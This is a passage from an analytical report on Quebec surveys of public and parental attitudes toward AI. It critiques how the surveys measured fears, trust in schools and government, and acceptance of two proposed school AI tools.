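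| Cybercrime | 60% saw a great or very great risk for Quebec (2021) | 58% feared fraud and cybercrime |
| Threat to humanity | Not among the AI statements (2018) | About 35% |
| Protecting data | 47% called it a priority for governments (2018) | 58% wanted guarantees from companies and institutions that use AI |

The figures in each row can't be read as a trend because the surveys measured concern differently. Barometer respondents had to rate every issue, while NETendances respondents ticked the main fears that came to mind, which takes more conviction than giving a rating. The cybercrime figures are nearly identical, but one is about a danger to Quebec from any source and the other is about generative AI.

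In NETendances, measured concern about privacy depends heavily on the question format. Among people who used generative AI, 42% ticked the security of personal data as one of their main fears, but 63% said they were fairly or very worried when asked directly about the privacy and security of their data. A journalist could report that privacy worries a minority of users or a clear majority, depending on which question they quote.

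The figures on respondents' own jobs are not comparable either, because NETendances asked only workers and students, and only about the effect of generative AI over the next three years. Of these respondents, 41% thought their job would probably not be affected, the same share as in 2024. Jean-François Lalonde, a computer vision researcher at Université Laval who comments on the results in the report, expects a larger effect on the labour market than the respondents do.

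Almost every fear on the list was more common among non-users than among users. Personal data worried 59% of non-users and 42% of users, and a threat to humanity worried 41% of non-users and 30% of users. The main exception was the environment, which more users mentioned. Trying AI may reduce people's fears, but people who fear it are also less likely to try it. Among non-users, 41% cited not wanting to share personal information as a reason for not using AI. Between 2024 and 2025, users' average trust in AI's everyday advice rose from 5.3 to 6.1 out of 10, while non-users' trust fell from 4.3 to 3.9. Non-users may have become more suspicious, or the least suspicious of them may have started using AI and so left the group.

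The number of users grew by more than half, while the share of users who were worried about their data stayed about the same. In terms of the Barometer's model, many people seem to have decided that the benefits were worth a risk they still took seriously. Some protected themselves by limiting what they shared. Only 16% of users and people who planned to become users would share intimate experiences with an AI tool to get better answers, and 11% would share their investment choices.

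NETendances has less information about government. Respondents split almost evenly on whether it was acceptable for "a company or an institution" to use generative AI to answer messages or process requests automatically. That wording covers both banks and ministries, so the answers can't show whether Quebecers would accept AI more readily from one than from the other. In the only question about a political figure, 61% found it unacceptable for an elected official to write a speech with AI.

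People agreed more on the conditions. Fifty-eight percent wanted companies and institutions to tell the public whenever they use AI, the same share that wanted guarantees for personal data. Another question found that 57% wanted humans to supervise AI's decisions systematically, and 48% wanted a right to contest an automated decision. These answers are more useful to a legislator than the general distrust in the Barometer, because each describes something a law could require. They do not show whether people would trust the government to enforce such laws.

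## What parents said about AI in schools

De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin surveyed parents about AI, personal data and trust, collecting 3,264 complete responses between October and December 2024. The parents had a direct stake because the personal data in question came from their own children's school records. About four in five respondents accepted the two AI tools described in the questionnaire, most with reservations. About one in nine refused both tools every time they were asked.

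### An open link

Four federations of parents' groups, covering public, English-language and private schools, shared the survey link through their networks from October. Three of them had also helped with the questionnaire. In December, the education ministry tried to bring in more answers by mentioning the survey in a note to the heads of school service centres and school boards, and in an internal note.

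*Invitation to participate in an online survey*, from EPCAQ, an association of English-speaking parents' committees, describes a survey of about 30 questions that takes 15 minutes. Participation was "voluntary and unrestricted". The answers were anonymous and the researchers promised to collect no other information, so they had little way to check that each respondent was a parent and had answered only once.

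The respondents seem to have been unusually comfortable with AI. 83% said they knew what it was, and about two-thirds had tried generative AI. Université Laval's *Une majorité d'internautes a de la difficulté à reconnaître l'intervention de l'intelligence* (2025) reports that only 33% of Quebec's adult internet users had ever tried generative AI, and that one in ten thought they knew AI well. The questions differ, and parents of schoolchildren are younger than adults overall, but age probably explains only part of the gap. However, only 16% of respondents said they turned to parents' associations for information about education, so the survey link evidently reached many parents who don't regularly rely on the associations.

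De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin call the study exploratory and describe no weighting. The percentages apply to the 3,264 people who answered, although the two researchers often attribute them to "the parents of Quebec". Self-selection could have shifted these percentages considerably. For example, 10.9% of respondents refused both tools throughout. If such parents were twice as likely as others to answer, their true share would be about 6%, and if they were half as likely, about 20%. Either is plausible, because strong opponents have a reason to speak up, but people who distrust schools and government may ignore a survey link from them.

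### Benefits and risks

The questionnaire asked respondents to rate the importance of six possible benefits. They gave the highest ratings to spotting struggling pupils early and to supporting pupils with disabilities or learning difficulties. About 80% called the second important or very important. Real-time homework help drew more moderate support, at around 55%. Obvia's *L'IA à l'école* (2026), a briefing note for public bodies, wrongly lists homework help as one of the top two. The mistake may have arisen because the original report printed charts for only two of the six benefits, one of which was homework help.

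De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin present the result as 65.3% of parents seeing a strong benefit in AI, but parents rated how important the benefit was, not how likely AI was to provide it. A father who cares a great deal about help for disabled pupils could have ticked "very important" even if he doubted that software can provide it.

That figure comes from a score based on the six answers. The researchers divided the scale into three equal parts, and 65.3% of respondents scored in the top third, 27% in the middle and 7.7% in the bottom. If the score is a simple average of answers from 1 to 5, the top third begins at 3.67, so someone who answered "important" (4) to everything would count as seeing a strong benefit without ever choosing "very important".

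Respondents rated how likely each of seven harms was and how serious it would be. For each harm, between 65% and 75% chose "possible" or "certain", and between 65% and 85% chose "very serious" or "extremely serious". "Possible" (*C'est possible*) was the second-highest of five answers, above "moderately possible", but people also use the word for things they think could happen and probably won't.

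Five of the seven risks concerned data and errors, such as a public leak of a child's records or a system predicting that a struggling pupil will pass the year. Respondents were most certain about the two that concerned teachers. A quarter were certain that AI tools would harm contact between pupils and teachers, and another 42% thought it possible. A quarter were also certain that the tools would reduce teachers' autonomy and use of professional judgment. *Recommandations éthiques de l'intelligence artificielle en éducation* (Vallerand, 2026), guidance published by the education ministry, also raises this second concern, citing research on the risk that school staff may take an AI system's results as neutral and defer to them instead of using their own judgment.

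The overall risk score put 32.8% of respondents at high risk, 61.2% at medium and 5.9% at low. The authors do not explain how they combined likelihood and seriousness, and the method affects the result. Suppose a parent rated every risk "possible" and "very serious", or 4 and 4. Adding the ratings gives 8, in the top third of a scale from 2 to 10. Multiplying them, as risk analysts often do, gives 16, in the middle third of a scale from 1 to 25. Multiplication would help explain why only a third of respondents were placed in the high-risk group when most of them thought the individual harms very serious. The medium group may well include many worried parents. Because the high-risk group was probably harder to reach, the 65.3% figure for benefits and the 32.8% figure for risks do not show that benefits outweigh risks two to one.

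Women were more likely than men to see a high risk. So were people in the regions outside the main cities, while people in the Quebec City area were less likely to see one. Men were overrepresented among the few who saw a low risk, as were parents with no more than secondary schooling. The authors publish no percentages for these groups, so the size of the differences is unclear.

None of the seven risks concerned pupils' own use of chatbots. Obvia's 2026 note mentions cheating and intellectual laziness, which many parents would surely have mentioned too. This omission has become more serious since the survey. Université Laval's *Plus de la moitié des internautes du Québec utilisent un outil d'intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of adult internet users who were studying used generative AI in their studies.

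### Trust in teachers, schools and government

Respondents answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted each group with school data.

| Trusted to… | Teachers | Schools | Government institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep school data secure | 77.6% | 74.4% | 65.9% |
| be transparent about how the data are used | 78.0% | 69.2% | 53.0% |
| develop fair technologies and services | not asked | 67.3% | 53.0% |

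The fairness chart has bars only for schools and government. This matches the stated count of eight trust questions (three on security, three on transparency and two on fairness), so the survey evidently had no fairness question about teachers.

In their list of main results, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin write that parents place very little trust (*très peu*) in government institutions, particularly on transparency and fairness. But their own charts show that a majority trusted the government on all three points, and nearly two-thirds did on security. Government did come last each time, and a ministry that plans to use school records should take seriously the 47% who said no.

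The authors also say that respondents trusted schools, government and teachers more on security than on transparency, but this is not true of teachers.

These levels look high compared with the Barometer's low figures for trust in government to keep data confidential. Part of the difference must come from the answer choices, since the Barometer has a middle option, while parents with lukewarm views had to answer yes or no.

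### Two tools, three requests for agreement

The questionnaire then described an app that gives pupils personalized tutoring and a dashboard that helps teachers with daily tasks and analyses data to find learning problems in the class. Respondents said whether they agreed to each tool's introduction after reading its description, again after reading about its expected benefits, and a third time after reading about safeguards meant to answer parents' concerns. The published results cover the first and last answers.

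| Answer | App, first | App, last | Dashboard, first | Dashboard, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, without reservation | 24.9% | 37.2% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| Yes, with reservations | 54.8% | 44.4% | 50.9% | 38.5% |
| All yes answers | 79.7% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 79.8% |
| No | 16.8% | 15.0% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Don't know | 3.5% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the change was from agreement with reservations to agreement without them. For the app, the number of respondents who said yes without reservation rose by 400 between the first step and the last, while "yes, with reservations" fell by 340 and "no" fell by 59. For the dashboard, the unreserved yes rose by 514, while the reserved yes fell by 406 and "no" fell by 94. These are net changes, so some individuals may have moved the other way.

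De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin attribute the change to the extra information. They may be right, but the study can't show it, because everyone read the same favourable material and there was no comparison group. People who are asked the same question again, just after reading a list of safeguards, can guess which answer the researchers want. A tool may also seem less strange the third time people think about it, whatever they read in between. To separate these effects, the team would have needed to repeat the question to some randomly chosen respondents without giving them the new information. Another group could have read about the drawbacks as well as the benefits. Without the middle answers, nobody can tell whether the benefits or the safeguards had more effect.

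The figures show only that many respondents had reservations they said in the survey they would drop if promised safeguards. In a real school, their acceptance would also depend on whether the safeguards worked.

Another Montreal team used a design better suited to finding out what changes people's minds. In *Multi-stakeholder Perspective on Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Acceptability in Education*, Karran, Charland and colleagues (2024) presented four school scenarios to 1,198 participants, including students, teachers and parents. They varied how much the AI decided by itself, how transparent it was, how well it explained its results and how it handled privacy, with two levels of each, making 16 combinations. The team recruited through a partner institution and social media, so its totals do not represent Quebecers either, but it could compare answers to different versions of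 a tool. The AI's independence, transparency and explanations affected willingness to use it partly by changing whether participants saw it as fair, trustworthy and useful to people generally. Acceptance also varied between the groups, so parents' answers may not be a good guide to what teachers would accept.

### The parents who refused every time

In the ministry's survey, 356 people (10.9%) said no all six times. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin call this the "inflexible no" (*Non inflexible*). These respondents were more likely than the whole sample to live outside the Montreal and Quebec City areas and to have only primary or secondary schooling. They were also more likely to say they knew exactly what AI and generative AI were, yet half had never used a tool such as ChatGPT, compared with about a third of all respondents. A person can read a lot about a technology and decide not to use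 it, though the authors present this as a contradiction.

Trust separates the 356 refusers from the other 2,908 respondents more sharply than anything else in the survey. Of the refusers, 241 (67.7%) answered no to all eight trust questions, compared with only 17 (0.6%) of the others. The authors give the total once as 257 and once as 258. The difference fits their view that trust is the keystone of acceptability, but the causal direction is uncertain, since someone who has already decided against AI in schools may refuse to trust anybody who would run it. Distrust also doesn't fully explain the refusals, because 115 refusers trusted at least one institution or group on something.

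Some of the refusers may have been answering in protest. Nearly one in five of them rated all seven risks both "certain" and "extremely serious". They may have sincerely held that view, or they may have just clicked the most negative option all the way down the page. Completion times would help tell the two apart.

Parents with less schooling were overrepresented among those who saw a low risk, those who trusted nobody and those who always refused. They probably include both relaxed and strongly opposed parents, and a campaign that treated "less educated parents" as a single audience would miss this difference.

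### What to do about the opposition

De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin write that any effort to raise awareness seems insufficient for the refusers, yet their conclusion calls for considerable investment in communication and awareness to win these parents over. Both statements go further than the evidence. The 15-minute questionnaire tested a few short texts about two imaginary tools, and parents who remained opposed after reading them are not necessarily inflexible. They might accept a tool that used no personal data, or one that parents could decline.

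The authors also say the refusals may come from legitimate caution (*prudence et circonspection légitime*) or from ideological resistance to AI and the institutions introducing it. They report no answers that would distinguish the two. If the caution is legitimate, the ministry has reason to change the tools or the rules rather than try harder to persuade people.

Obvia's own later note gives some support to the cautious reading. It says that schools have tried personalized teaching for decades with few conclusive results for learning, and warns that AI versions could reinforce a pupil's misunderstandings. The survey's first scenario was personalized tutoring, so parents who doubted the app were close to the position Obvia took sixteen months after the survey closed. The note still generalizes the 10.9% to "about 1 parent in 10" in Quebec, which the sample cannot support, but it recommends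 consulting parents as well as informing them.

If the ministry runs a campaign, teachers would be its best messengers. For information about education, 73% of respondents turned to teachers, 38% to the ministry and 20% to social media. This assumes that teachers want the tools, which this survey could not measure.

Vallerand's guidance, which Obvia coordinated, recommends an information campaign once an AI system is ready for use, partly to counter irrational distrust. It also says that parents have a right to be heard about systems that concern them, and it ranks ways of involving them. Surveys count as "consultation", which takes few resources but has little ethical impact on the system. "Co-creation" is at the other end of the ranking, with a small group that meets the developers regularly and helps define the system's purpose. The projects listed for the ministry's AI centre include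 a tool to help prevent pupils from dropping out, which would have much the same purpose as the dashboard in the second scenario. Parents in a co-creation group could object to a particular use of their children's data while the developers could still change it.
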